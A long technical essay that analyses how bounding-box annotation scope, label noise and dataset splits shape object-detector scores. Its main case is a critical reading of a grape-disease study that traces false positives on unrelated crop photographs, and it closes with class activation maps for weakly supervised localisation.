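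They also sorted the local boxes by area and trained on each group separately. AP50 was 74.5 for boxes of up to 1,000 pixels, 63.7 for those between 1,000 and 1,500, and 30.2 for larger ones. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence for small boxes, which contain less soil. However, the group counts (74,970, 23,058 and 9,432) add up to the total number of local boxes, so the groups contain different seedlings rather than the same seedlings boxed at three sizes. Only the comparison between 66.5 and 60.2 is therefore about annotation scope. The group of large boxes also has under 9% of the total. If the other seedlings in those images stayed unboxed, the detector learned to treat them as background, which could explain much of the drop to 30.2.

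Even those two scores are hard to interpret because of how the images were split. Wang and colleagues rotated, flipped and changed the brightness of 1,000 image patches to produce a set of 6,000, then randomly assigned 70% of that set to training. If every patch has six versions, the chance that a test image has none of its other five versions in the training set is about $0.3^5$, or 0.2%. Almost every test image therefore had another version of itself in the training set. This probably inflated both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount, and the gap between them is only 6.3 points.

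### A better detector or an easier target

Both studies appear to score each scheme against test boxes drawn by the same rule as its training boxes. Neither states this, but a detector that draws boxes round whole leaves could hardly reach an AP50 of 79 against boxes round small spots. The scores therefore depend on how hard each kind of box is to reproduce, as well as on how well the detector recognises the disease.

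Suppose a leaf has four patches of mildew and a detector finds three. With local boxes, its recall on that leaf is 75%. With one global box around the leaf, recall is 100% if the detector finds the leaf's outline and at least one patch. Its ability to recognise mildew is the same in both cases. Semi-global boxes can give a lower recall than either, because their edges depend on the outermost patches. Missing one patch near the tip of the leaf might halve the predicted box, and the detection could then count as a miss.

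Vague edges add to the problem. *Can We Trust Bounding Box Annotations for Object Detection?* (Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung, 2022) shows that small differences in how people draw boxes can considerably change IoU, and therefore AP, particularly for small objects and strict thresholds. The detector may have found some of the "missed" mildew in the local scheme but boxed it differently from the annotator. Reporting AP at a looser threshold, such as an IoU of 0.2, would give an idea of how much.

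In the wheat study, this effect works in the opposite direction. The local boxes are smaller, so the local scheme scored higher despite a stricter test, which makes a real advantage somewhat more likely. But whole-plant boxes overlap heavily where seedlings grow close together, and YOLOv5 deletes detections that overlap a more confident one too much, since they are usually duplicates. Some of the 6.3-point gap could come from correct whole-plant detections that it deleted.

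A fairer comparison would give all the detectors the same task. For paprika, the task could be to identify which leaves have which disease, ignoring the shape of the boxes. The wheat detector is meant for counting seedlings, so counting error would be a sensible score for both schemes.

Neither study tests performance under distribution shift. Xu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Plant disease recognition datasets in the age of deep learning*, point out that a random split can put nearly identical photographs of the same symptom in both the training and test sets. They recommend splitting by place or date. Three of them also worked on the paprika study, where they acknowledge that such leakage may have inflated the scores. Ten-fold cross-validation is an in-distribution test, so it could not reveal a shortcut specific to the study's greenhouse.

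### Pedestrians and handguns

When a parked car hides part of a pedestrian, an annotator can box the visible part or, as in the written rule mentioned earlier, the estimated full body. If the car hides the lower 60% of the body and both boxes are equally wide, their IoU is 0.4, which is too low to count as a match at the usual threshold.

The two rules also put different pixels inside the box. More than half of this full-body box shows the car, and a two-stage detector would learn from those features under the label "pedestrian". That might encourage it to treat parked cars as evidence of pedestrians, but it would also have to learn how a head and shoulders relate to the rest of a body, which is useful. Visible-part boxes contain less of the car, but their height depends on both the obstruction and the person's distance. These are inferences from the geometry, and testing them would require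 both kinds of box on the same pedestrians, as in the paprika study.

With handguns, the object itself can be tiny, and the hand that holds it is easier to find. Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, used a pose-estimation model to locate people's elbows and wrists, placed a box round each hand, and trained a classifier to decide whether it contained a gun. Their hand boxes are usually larger than the annotated gun boxes, so they replaced IoU with the intersection over the smaller of the two areas:

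$$\text{IoMin}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

If a gun box 20 pixels square lies inside a hand box 60 pixels square, the IoU is only 0.11 but the IoMin is 1. IoMin stops a difference in scope from counting as an error, but it also gives a perfect score to any box containing the whole gun, even one that covers the entire image.

Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues compared this classifier with YOLOv3, which predicts boxes itself, and with a version of the classifier that also received the person's pose as input. The first test set came from the same collection of YouTube videos as some of the training images, and the second from a dataset of surveillance-style scenes that they had not used for training:

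| Method | AP, YouTube | AP, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 61.4 | 20.1 |
| Hand regions | 79.1 | 24.7 |
| Hand regions with pose | 83.9 | 34.7 |

The classifier that used only hand regions was more accurate than YOLOv3 on both datasets, but each kept only about a third of its AP on the new one. So there is little sign that the wider region made detection more robust. The version with pose kept somewhat more of its AP, about 41%.

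This was not a controlled test of box scope, because YOLOv3 had to search the whole image while the classifier received hand regions from a separate model. A controlled test would train two otherwise identical detectors, one on gun boxes and the other on hand boxes.

### When datasets follow different rules

A new dataset often brings new annotation rules as well as new images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of how detectors cope with distribution shift, lists annotation differences as one of five causes of such shifts, including differences in how tightly people draw boxes and how finely they divide classes. The survey notes that formal definitions of distribution shift often overlook this cause. A mismatch with the new annotation rules lowers AP just as any other model error does, which is why the grape detector's AP for mosaic virus fell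 to 0 on the cropped boxes.

The re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues shows how much the annotations alone can change a score. They tested the same detectors on the same KITTI street photographs, first with the original boxes and then with their own:

| Detector | AP50-95, original boxes | AP50-95, new boxes |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
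| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text prompt, went from last of the four detectors to first. The other three had trained on KITTI's original annotations. This ranking clearly was not stable, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings across all their datasets as largely stable. They suggest that the three trained detectors had become biased towards the original data, while many of Grounding DINO's apparent false positives were real objects that had no box. Some of the new boxes lie in KITTI's "don't care" regions, so the convention here is mainly about which objects get a box rather than how large the box is.

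When the images change as well, it is harder to tell how much of a drop is due to the annotations. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines three collections of surveillance images. Two of them, a set of staged crime scenes and a mock attack filmed by three cameras, already had handgun boxes. Yellapragada and colleagues drew the person boxes themselves, as well as the handgun boxes for the third collection, which shows real robberies and shootings. A difference between annotation teams could therefore affect the handgun scores, but is unlikely to explain changes in the person scores.

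They trained detectors on two collections at a time and tested them on the remaining one. On the real crimes, Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 3.7 for handguns and 16.0 for people, compared with 43.4 and 87.2 when it had trained on that collection. The drop for people is presumably because the real-crime images are smaller and blurrier than the staged ones. On the mock attack, training on the other two collections instead raised AP50 for people from 80.0 to 86.4 but lowered it for handguns from 43.7 to 22.1.

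A different convention for handgun boxes could partly explain the second case. Other possible reasons are that handguns are much smaller than people and that the mock attack includes knives and shotguns, which count as background. The comparison is also approximate, because Yellapragada and colleagues tested transfer on the entire third collection but used only a held-out part for the other scores.

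For such small objects, a slight offset can turn a detection into an error. The average handgun in the real-crime images is about 16 pixels across. If a box 16 pixels square is off by 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, the IoU is 0.49, just too low for a match. The same offset on a box 319 pixels square, the average size of a person in the mock attack, gives an IoU of 0.96.

Deshmukh and colleagues recommend checking the stages of a detector separately. One check is to give the detector the annotated boxes and measure only whether it gets the classes right. Another is to measure how far off the predicted boxes are among correct detections. If the classes are still right on the new dataset but overall AP has fallen sharply, the problem is in finding or placing the boxes. A convention mismatch should produce a regular pattern, such as predicted boxes that are nearly always about twice the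 annotated area, whereas a failure to recognise an object would not.

### Noisy boxes and how to correct them

Random errors in how boxes are drawn are a separate problem from the choice of how much to box, because a detector can learn a consistent drawing rule but can't predict random errors.

To measure the effect of noise, Dong and colleagues deliberately damaged the training boxes of their symptom-adaptive scheme. They deleted boxes or changed their class with a probability of 5% to 50%. They also moved and resized them at random:

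$$x'=x\pm0.5\,\Delta_x w,\qquad w'=w\pm\Delta_w w$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal centre of the box and $w$ is its width. The vertical centre and height change in the same way. The maximum of each $\Delta$ also ranged from 5% to 50%.

Moving the boxes hurt performance most, and resizing or deleting them hurt it least. Lost overlap doesn't obviously explain the difference between moving and resizing, because when either change is capped at 30%, a typical one leaves an IoU of roughly 0.75 with the original box. Combining wrong classes, moves and resizes brought mAP50 below 70 at 15% noise, whereas it was still above 70 with 30% of the boxes missing.

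Superfluous boxes also lowered accuracy. Experts had removed 551 boxes around blurry symptoms from the symptom-adaptive set, and when Dong and colleagues restored them, mAP50 fell from 90.6 to 86.1.

Ordinary data augmentation can also add noise to the boxes. Rotating an image by 45° turns a square box into a diamond, and the upright rectangle drawn around it has twice the area. For a round lesion, the new box has an IoU of 0.5 with a tight box. In the paprika study, rotations by multiples of 90° raised mAP50 from 90.6 to 93.1, whereas random rotations of up to 45° raised it only to 91.1.

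Annotators add noise to the labels when they choose the scope of a box inconsistently. Xu and colleagues warn that different people, or the same person on different days, may box the same disease at different levels, which they argue makes training unstable and test scores inaccurate. Even the local rule can be applied inconsistently, because it requires one box for "dense" symptoms and people disagree about what counts as dense.

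Some methods are designed to repair noisy boxes automatically. *FMG-DET* (Hannan, Doster and colleagues, 2025) prompts Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, once with the noisy box and once with its centre, which gives several candidate masks. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, then scores how well each mask matches the class name. The method draws a tight box round the mask with the best combined score, but keeps the original box if the new one differs too much. During training, a small network learns to blend the original and corrected boxes.

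They tested this on Pascal VOC with random shifts and rescaling of increasing size. The figures are mAP:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.3 | 71.9 | 44.3 | 19.3 | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| FMG-DET | 75.7 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 46.5 |

The correction improves performance a great deal when the boxes are very noisy, but lowers it by 1.6 points when they are clean. Hannan and colleagues note that their random noise is harder for a model to learn than the consistent mistakes people tend to make, so real annotation errors may reduce performance less.

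This kind of correction also assumes that the right box fits tightly around the visible object. That suits Pascal VOC, but elsewhere the correction could undo a deliberate choice of what to box. A full-body box around a half-hidden pedestrian might shrink to the visible part, and a box around a patch of mildew might grow to fit the leaf. The limit on how far a box can change would prevent only the larger of these changes.

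Another approach is to flag suspicious annotations for a person to check. Penquitt and colleagues tested three published methods on the real errors they had found in the four datasets. All three did worse than a simple baseline that takes the detections matching no annotation and ranks them by confidence. The baseline's own F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from only 34% on Cityscapes to 59% on KITTI.

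## When one class is boxed more widely than the others

Random errors of this kind affect every class in much the same way. In Wang's grape dataset, the boxes differ systematically between classes, because annotators mostly drew them around whole leaves for mosaic virus and around individual lesions for the other five diseases. To find out what a detector learns from this, Wang changed the boxes of one class at a time, retrained the detector, and counted its detections in photographs that contain no grapes.

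An unnamed publisher shared the dataset on Roboflow Universe, a site for sharing annotated images. It contains close-ups with blurred backgrounds, field photographs of diseased clusters held in the hand, and collages. In one collage, a single mosaic virus box encloses a leaf, while nine small boxes mark powdery mildew on the berries beside it. Of the mosaic virus boxes, 58% cover more than 30% of the image, about the size of a whole leaf, but the small ones look more like boxes around lesions.

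### The rarest class gets the best score

Wang trained two transformer detectors and two sizes of YOLO11, the smaller one also at a higher resolution. The largest model had 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, but mAP50 on the test images ranged only from 0.836 to 0.851. Across five runs of the smallest model with different random seeds, mAP50 had a standard deviation of 0.007, so chance could explain the differences between models.

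All five did best on mosaic virus, with an AP50-95 between 0.74 and 0.79, although it has the fewest boxes in the dataset and only 63 in the test images. The table gives the results for the smallest model, together with its false positives on the photographs without grapes:

| Disease | Median box (% of image) | Share of all boxes (%) | AP50-95 | Share of false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
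| Mosaic virus | 43.16 | 4.9 | 0.761 | 65.7 |
| Botrytis (gray mold) | 8.12 | 12.9 | 0.345 | 31.3 |
| Ulcer disease | 3.29 | 12.9 | 0.555 | 0.0 |
| Downy mildew | 2.39 | 14.5 | 0.496 | 2.4 |
| Powdery mildew | 2.01 | 19.4 | 0.371 | 0.0 |
| Black rot | 0.57 | 35.3 | 0.567 | 0.5 |

Size probably explains part of the high score. All five detectors had an AP three to four times as high on large objects as on small ones. But a wide box doesn't guarantee a good score, since botrytis has the second-widest boxes and the lowest AP.

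The in-distribution test showed almost no confusion between diseases. Of the 1,242 annotated boxes in the test images, the smallest model assigned the wrong class to only four. Its other errors were 179 missed boxes and 359 boxes drawn on areas the annotators had treated as background.

### Photographs without grapes

Wang used FieldPlant, a set of 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato, as a negative control. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the smallest YOLO11 drew 12,221 boxes, with at least one in 71.7% of the images. It labelled 65.7% of the boxes mosaic virus, 13.4 times that class's share of the grape annotations.

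A higher confidence threshold would not remove the problem. The detector reported mosaic virus with confidence above 0.5 in 1,408 images and above 0.7 in 744, and its highest score was 0.948. A threshold high enough to exclude these detections would also exclude many correct detections on grapes.

Box size fits these errors better than class imbalance does, since the two diseases with the widest boxes received 97% of the false positives. The pattern does not hold among the other diseases, where ulcer disease has a larger median box than downy mildew but received almost no false positives. Botrytis's share of the false positives was 2.4 times its share of the annotations, although one of Wang's figure captions describes mosaic virus as the only over-represented class.

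The other four detectors have the same unusually high AP for mosaic virus, but Wang did not run them on FieldPlant, so it is unknown whether they also predict it on maize.

### The green-leaf explanation

Wang first suspected that the detector reports mosaic virus whenever an image contains a large green leaf. To test this, Wang measured the largest connected green region in each FieldPlant photograph:

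| Largest green region (share of image) | Images | Images with a mosaic virus detection |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 31 | 6.5% |
| 5–15% | 171 | 14.6% |
| 15–30% | 678 | 40.7% |
| 30–50% | 1,222 | 52.6% |
| 50–70% | 1,230 | 51.7% |
| Over 70% | 1,824 | 30.4% |

If the rule were right, the last row would have the highest rate. The overall correlation is −0.09, and the median green region is about the same size in images with detections (58.6%) as in images without them (57.0%). Wang therefore withdrew the explanation.

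The low correlation rules out the simple version of the rule, in which more green always means more mosaic virus. The amount of green could still matter, because a rate that rises and then falls can produce a correlation near zero. The test also measured only colour, so it could not distinguish one big leaf from a patch of weeds.

The size of the false boxes is better evidence against the explanation that the detector simply learned to treat leaf-sized regions as mosaic virus. Such a detector should draw leaf-sized boxes, but the median false box covers 3.8% of the image, whereas 90% of the mosaic virus boxes in the grape dataset cover more than 5.3%. The rates in the table imply that the detector reported the disease in about 41% of the images. It drew some 8,000 false boxes for that class, so the images where it reported the disease had several each on average. It seems to respond to patches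 of leaf or background rather than to whole leaves.

It also means that a size filter would not help, because the false mosaic virus boxes are about as big as ordinary boxes for botrytis or ulcer disease. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) describes the opposite pattern in Grounding DINO, whose false boxes tend to be very large, with one around the entire image often among the most confident. A user can discard those by size.

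### Retraining with different boxes

Since the images did not reveal what triggered the detections, Wang turned to counterfactual retraining and produced four altered versions of the dataset. Each time, the smallest YOLO11 trained with the same settings and the same random seed as before. To save time, Wang decoded the FieldPlant photographs at a quarter of their resolution for these tests and re-ran the original detector in the same way. That lowered its total from 12,221 false positives to 9,176, which is the baseline here:

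| Training data | Mosaic virus | All other classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original boxes | 5,379 | 3,797 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic virus boxes shrunk | 1,805 | 4,166 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic virus removed | 0 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
| Botrytis boxes shrunk | about 2,990 | about 970 | 3,956 |
| Black rot boxes widened | 3,718 | 3,714 | 7,432 |

Wang shrank every mosaic virus box to the central quarter of its area, which reduced the median box from 43.2% of the image to 10.8%. Mosaic virus mottles the whole leaf, so the smaller boxes still contain symptoms. False positives for the class fell by 66%. Its AP50-95 fell from 0.761 to 0.455, measured against test boxes shrunk the same way because the smaller predictions overlap the original boxes too little to match. AP for the other five diseases changed by less than it had varied between random seeds.

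The lower AP is weak evidence of a shortcut, because smaller boxes are harder to match. The reverse happened in the black rot experiment, where widening the boxes raised AP50-95 from 0.567 to 0.855 without producing any false positives for black rot. So a class can have wide boxes and a very high score without being the class a detector reports on unfamiliar plants.

The fall in false positives is more informative. Wang argues that a harder detection task cannot explain this fall, but it might explain part of it, because a detector like YOLO11 can learn to give smaller boxes lower class scores. If shrinking the boxes lowered the scores for mosaic virus everywhere, fewer false positives would exceed the fixed threshold of 0.25, even if the detector were still just as likely to confuse cassava with diseased grape leaves.

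One check would be to choose a separate threshold for each retrained detector, so that all of them find the same share of mosaic virus on the grape test images. Another would be to combine the two image sets. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding 3,772 images without any COCO objects to the 5,000 COCO validation images and computing AP over both. A false positive then lowers AP only if it scores higher than some of the correct detections. For YOLOv9-E, the largest YOLOv9 model, AP50 falls from 72.8 to 65.7 when these images are added. The same calculation for mosaic virus would show whether its false positives became rarer relative to correct detections or only received lower scores.

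When the detector could no longer report mosaic virus, it mostly assigned the unfamiliar leaves to other diseases instead of leaving them alone. False positives for the other five classes rose from 3,797 to 7,056, so the new ones replaced about 60% of the mosaic virus detections that had disappeared. False positives for botrytis rose by 51%, from 3,537 to 5,350, and those for downy mildew rose from 215 to 1,225. The remaining three diseases together rose from 45 to 481.

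Wang describes this as a shift to the next most widely boxed classes, but ulcer disease has the next largest median box size after botrytis, and it received at most 481 false positives. Botrytis and downy mildew were also already the second and third most frequent errors before the change. This comparison is also less controlled than the others, because deleting the class left some images without boxes, and the training set shrank from 2,631 to 2,354 images.

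**Shrinking the botrytis boxes instead.** Wang included a version with smaller botrytis boxes to check whether any disturbance of the annotations would reduce false positives for mosaic virus, and calls it a placebo control. Cropping the botrytis boxes to a quarter of their area reduced their median area from 8.12% of the image to 2.03%. False positives fell by 84% for botrytis, but also by 44% for mosaic virus, although its boxes were unchanged.

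This makes the effect of box size seem less specific to one class than the mosaic virus experiment suggests, where botrytis hardly changed (up 4%). Wang concludes that wide boxes in any class make the detector more likely to report a disease on unfamiliar images. That would also explain why this version had the fewest errors of the five. But mosaic virus made up a larger share of the remaining errors, about 75% compared with 59% at the start. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the number of errors or their concentration in one class matters more.

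### The test that narrowed the claim

The first three retrainings all shrank or removed boxes. They could show that narrower boxes weaken the effect, but not that wide boxes are enough to increase a class's false positives. Wang therefore enlarged the boxes for black rot, which had the smallest boxes and only 38 false positives in the baseline.

In each image, Wang replaced the black rot boxes with a single rectangle enclosing them all. This reduced 4,237 boxes to 476, with a median area of 40.4% of the image. The black rot annotations now closely resembled those for mosaic virus, which has 593 boxes with a median area of 43.2%. Black rot made up 5.8% of all annotations, compared with 4.9% for mosaic virus in the original dataset, and both classes typically had one box per image.

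Before the training run finished, Wang set criteria for judging whether the widest boxes determine which class the detector reports, and recorded them in a script header. Wang would conclude that they do if black rot received more than 10% of the false positives and mosaic virus's share fell markedly. A black rot share between 2% and 10% would indicate a partial tendency. A share below 2%, with mosaic virus still dominant, would refute the hypothesis.

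The retrained detector drew no black rot boxes on the 5,156 photographs. Even when Wang lowered the confidence threshold to 0.001 on every sixth image, its highest score for black rot was 0.009, compared with 0.630 for the original detector on the same sample. It could still recognise the disease on the grape test images, where its AP50 for black rot was 0.990. Half of the false positives were still labelled mosaic virus.

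This result rules out the original hypothesis that the detector assigns unfamiliar leaves to whichever class has the widest boxes. Wang's revised claim is that annotation scope affects how many false positives a class receives if it already tends to receive them, but not which class that is. The low-threshold check makes this the most secure of the four results, because a change in confidence scores could hardly turn thousands of likely errors into none.

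Wang further argues that the remaining difference between the two diseases must come from the photographs, since the annotations now match. The annotations match in median size, number and share, but perhaps not in how much they vary. More than a quarter of the mosaic virus boxes are small, and the false boxes are smaller still. Those small annotations may have taught the detector that a small patch of leaf can also be mosaic virus. Black rot had no comparable mix of deliberate leaf boxes and lesion boxes, although some of its enclosing rectangles may have been small.

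Wang cropped both the leaf-sized and the small mosaic virus boxes, so the 66% reduction could come from either. Two further retrainings would separate these possibilities, one that shrinks only the leaf-sized boxes and one that removes only the small ones.

The enclosing box also differs from a whole-leaf box because its edges depend on the outermost lesions. There were about nine lesions per image, and if they lay on different leaves or berries, the box would span several objects. This makes it closer to a semi-global box in the paprika study than to a global one. It would help to repeat the test with a different disease, ideally downy mildew, which already attracted some false positives and might respond differently from black rot.

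### How much the counts vary

Switching between full and quarter resolution when decoding the FieldPlant photographs changed the total number of false positives by a quarter, even though the software scaled every image to 640 pixels before detection. The detector's weights were the same, and a person would barely notice the difference between the images. False positives for mosaic virus fell by about a third, from roughly 8,030 to 5,379, while those for botrytis fell by only 8%.

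This sensitivity may arise because the detector responds to speckle, which might look a little like mottling. Reducing a 13-megapixel photograph to 640 pixels in one step can turn fine texture into speckle, depending on the method, and decoding at a lower resolution first smooths some of it away. Wang did not test this explanation, but blurring the photographs slightly before resizing them would be an easy way to do so.

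All the retrained detectors received photographs decoded the same way, so resolution does not explain the differences between them. The effect of resolution does show, however, that a 30% change in the count can come from something unrelated to disease or annotation. Widening the black rot boxes lowered the false positives for mosaic virus by 31%. Wang treats this as a second sign that one class's boxes affect another's errors, but that interpretation needs more support.

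Random variation between training runs is another concern. Wang measured how much AP varies over five seeds, but not how much false positives vary, and trained each altered version only once. A detector's scores on familiar grapes can be stable across seeds while its behaviour on maize varies widely, because training doesn't directly constrain how it responds to maize. Wang already has four more versions of the original detector, trained with different seeds. Running them on FieldPlant would need no further training and would show whether a change of 31%, 44% or 66% is unusual.

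The study is a single-author preprint that uses one dataset and, for the false-positive tests, one type of detector. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply since it came out in August 2026. The absence of any black rot detections and the large drop after the mosaic virus boxes shrank are probably real effects of the annotations. The smaller changes in classes whose boxes stayed the same are less certain.

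### A check that needs no images

Wang also proposes a statistic for finding uneven annotation scope before training. If $m_c$ is the median box area of class $c$, as a share of the image, then

$$R=\frac{\max_c m_c}{\operatorname{median}_c m_c}$$

In the grape data, the largest class median is 43.16%. The median of the six class medians is 2.84%, halfway between 2.39% and 3.29%, so $R=43.16/2.84=15.2$. Computing $R$ takes seconds because the annotation files already contain the width and height of every box.

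FieldPlant has an $R$ of only 2.6. Its largest class median is 87.46%, but the median across its 27 classes is also high, at 33.49%, because the annotators mostly boxed whole leaves. Wang pairs $R$ with the ratio between the two largest class medians, which shows whether one class is boxed much more widely than every other. That ratio is 5.32 for the grape data and 1.06 for FieldPlant, though leaving out classes with few boxes raises FieldPlant's ratio to as much as 1.89.

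A high $R$ can be reasonable. Canoski and colleagues describe a grape dataset, LDD, in which some classes are for complete leaves and bunches and others are for the diseased areas on them. A leaf class should have bigger boxes than a lesion class, just as a bus class should have bigger boxes than a tennis ball class. So $R$ can only point to a class worth inspecting, and someone has to look at the images to see whether the difference comes from the objects or from the rule for drawing boxes.

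$R$ also does not predict how many false positives a detector will produce. In the altered datasets, $R$ is 3.8 after the mosaic virus boxes shrink, 3.4 after that class is removed and 7.6 after the black rot boxes widen. It rises to 19.5 after the botrytis boxes shrink, because the typical class then has smaller boxes and mosaic virus stands out more. Yet that version had the fewest false positives, 3,956 compared with 9,176 for the original data.

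Wang acknowledges that the statistic also cannot predict which class will receive the false positives. In the black rot experiment, the two largest medians were almost equal (43.2% and 40.4%), but one class received half of the errors and the other none. Medians also don't show variation within a class, so $R$ would be the same whether the small mosaic virus boxes were all annotation mistakes or followed a deliberate second rule. A histogram of box sizes for each class would be about as quick to produce and would show variation both between and within classes.

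### What decides which class the detector reports

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that a detector can either ignore an unknown object or detect it as one of the classes it knows. Wang's best remaining guess is that the detector assigns the object to the class whose training images look most like the new images. Testing this would require measuring the distance between FieldPlant and each grape class in a feature space, then checking whether the closest classes receive the most false positives. The result could depend on which model supplies the features.

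Examples from everyday photographs fit this idea. Liu and colleagues found that COCO detectors often report koalas, sea lions and dugongs as bears. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows Faster R-CNN labelling a goat as a cow and a bed as a sofa. COCO's annotators generally boxed whole objects in every class, so this kind of error can occur without uneven annotation scope. The examples are selective, however. Liu and colleagues built their test set from images on which one strong detector had drawn a box with a confidence above 0.3, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often detectors make such mistakes on ordinary images.

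Some of the FieldPlant leaves may resemble mosaic virus because they have mosaic diseases. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) lists 1,898 of the dataset's 8,629 annotated leaves as having cassava mosaic disease and another 19 as having tomato mosaic virus. Both diseases cause mottling, and together they account for 22% of the annotations. Reporting grape mosaic virus on these leaves is still wrong, but the detector may have recognised the intended symptom on the wrong plant. That would be a failure to tell crops apart, which the grape dataset never required, rather than a shortcut based on box size.

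Wang does not break the false positives down by FieldPlant class, so the resemblance could account for most of them or very few. It cannot account for all of them, because FieldPlant has 1,917 leaves with a mosaic disease, which could appear in at most 1,917 images, and the detector reported mosaic virus in about 2,100. Comparing how often the detector reports mosaic virus on cassava mosaic leaves and on FieldPlant's 421 healthy cassava leaves would settle much of the question without retraining.

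Similar symptoms may also not be enough to make the detector report a disease. FieldPlant includes 1,978 tomato leaves with brown spots, and black rot makes brown spots on grape leaves, but the detector almost never reported black rot. Perhaps the spots differ in size or texture, or the detector identifies black rot partly from something else in the photographs. If most of those photographs shared a distinctive background, for instance, the detector could score very well on the grape test and never report black rot in a Cameroonian field. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) describes the plain grey or black backgrounds behind the leaves in that widely used collection, but Wang does not trace where the black rot images came from.

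Another possible answer is that a neural network falls back on a default when an input is unfamiliar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions on increasingly unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For binary cross-entropy, that guess is simply how often the target is 1. If a fraction $\pi$ of the targets are 1 and the network always outputs $s$, the average loss is

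$$-\pi\log s-(1-\pi)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=\pi$. A grape image has 3.65 boxes on average. With ten positive cells per box, about 37 of the 8,400 cells in a YOLO detector would be positive, so the best blind guess for "some disease here" is at most 0.4%. That is far below the threshold of 0.25, and a detector that fell back on it would draw no boxes at all.

The thousands of confident false positives therefore suggest that the detector found features it associated with mosaic virus. A default based on class frequency would also have favoured black rot. Either the FieldPlant photographs are too familiar for the drift to occur, or the drift does not apply well to detectors.

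The lack of healthy leaves in the grape data may matter too. Wang argues that this raises the overall number of false positives but that there is no reason for it to favour one disease. I think it could favour mosaic virus. If nearly every prominent leaf in training has either visible lesions or mosaic virus, the absence of lesions becomes evidence for mosaic virus. A healthy tomato leaf would then look more like mosaic virus than like black rot. Shrinking the boxes could weaken this association by reducing the leaf area that counts as positive.

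Adding healthy leaves would test this, and some work on other subjects suggests that images without a target can help. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) added such images to the training data of two YOLO models that detect litter in rivers. When these images made up 20% of the set, AP50-95 rose from 0.261 to 0.351 in one comparison and from 0.306 to 0.402 in another. At 30% and 40%, false positives rose again. The benefit was also uneven, because the share of missed objects increased from 0.37 to 0.52 for one kind of litter.

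Detectors that accept text prompts can also use a catch-all class. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) gives the detector YOLO-World an empty prompt alongside the name of the plant part it should find. Weak detections of leaf edges and other clutter then tend to go to the empty class, which reduces false positives. This is roughly the reverse of Wang's removal experiment, where removing the class that received most of the unfamiliar leaves pushed many of them into the other classes.

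Healthy grape leaves would be more informative than a catch-all class for the grape detector, because they would show whether it had learned to treat leaves without lesions as diseased. Wang lists this experiment as future work. Repeating it with both the original and the shrunken mosaic virus boxes would also show whether annotation scope still matters once the detector has been trained on healthy leaves.

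## Locating objects from image labels alone

When a dataset has only image-level labels, the label "duck" means that there is a duck somewhere in the photograph, and the training method has to work out where it is and how far it extends. Zhang, Han and colleagues point out in *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (2021) that such a label could refer to a distinctive part of the object, the whole object, or the object with some of its surroundings. The paprika annotators chose between similar options deliberately, but in weakly supervised localisation no annotator chooses, and the model ends up with whichever option helps it classify the image.

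### From a class score to a box

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that an ordinary image classifier already contains enough information to draw a rough box. The last convolutional layer of their network outputs a grid. In each cell $(x,y)$, unit $k$ has an activation $f_k(x,y)$, which is high if the image there contains the pattern that the unit responds to. The network averages each unit over the whole grid, multiplies the averages by a set of weights $w_k^c$ for class $c$, and adds them up. Leaving out the constant from the averaging, the class score $S_c$ is a sum of contributions from the individual cells:

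$$S_c=\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y)\qquad\text{with}\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The class activation map $M_c$ shows how much each cell adds to the score for class $c$. To get a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells whose values were above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the tightest rectangle around the largest connected group.

Suppose a classifier for "duck" has one unit for beaks and eyes, with a weight of 2, and one for feathers, with a weight of 1. If their activations at the duck's head are 4 and 2, the map there is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. At the tail, activations of 0 and 3 give 3. A full map might look like this, with the duck in columns 2 to 5, its tail on the left and its head on the right:

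| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper half of duck | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Lower half of duck | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The box depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold (share of maximum) | What lies above it | Box area in cells | IoU with the duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Duck and water | 18 | 0.44 |
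| 20% | Whole duck | 8 | 1.00 |
| 35% | Duck without its tail | 6 | 0.75 |
| 50% | Front half | 4 | 0.50 |
| 70% | Head | 2 | 0.25 |

All five boxes come from the same map and the same class score, 50. The classification loss depends only on the score, so it can't be used to choose a threshold.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhou and colleagues counted an image as correct if one of five guesses had both the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. Their best network had an error of 42.9% on the test set. A network from the same family, trained on boxes, had an error of 26.7%.

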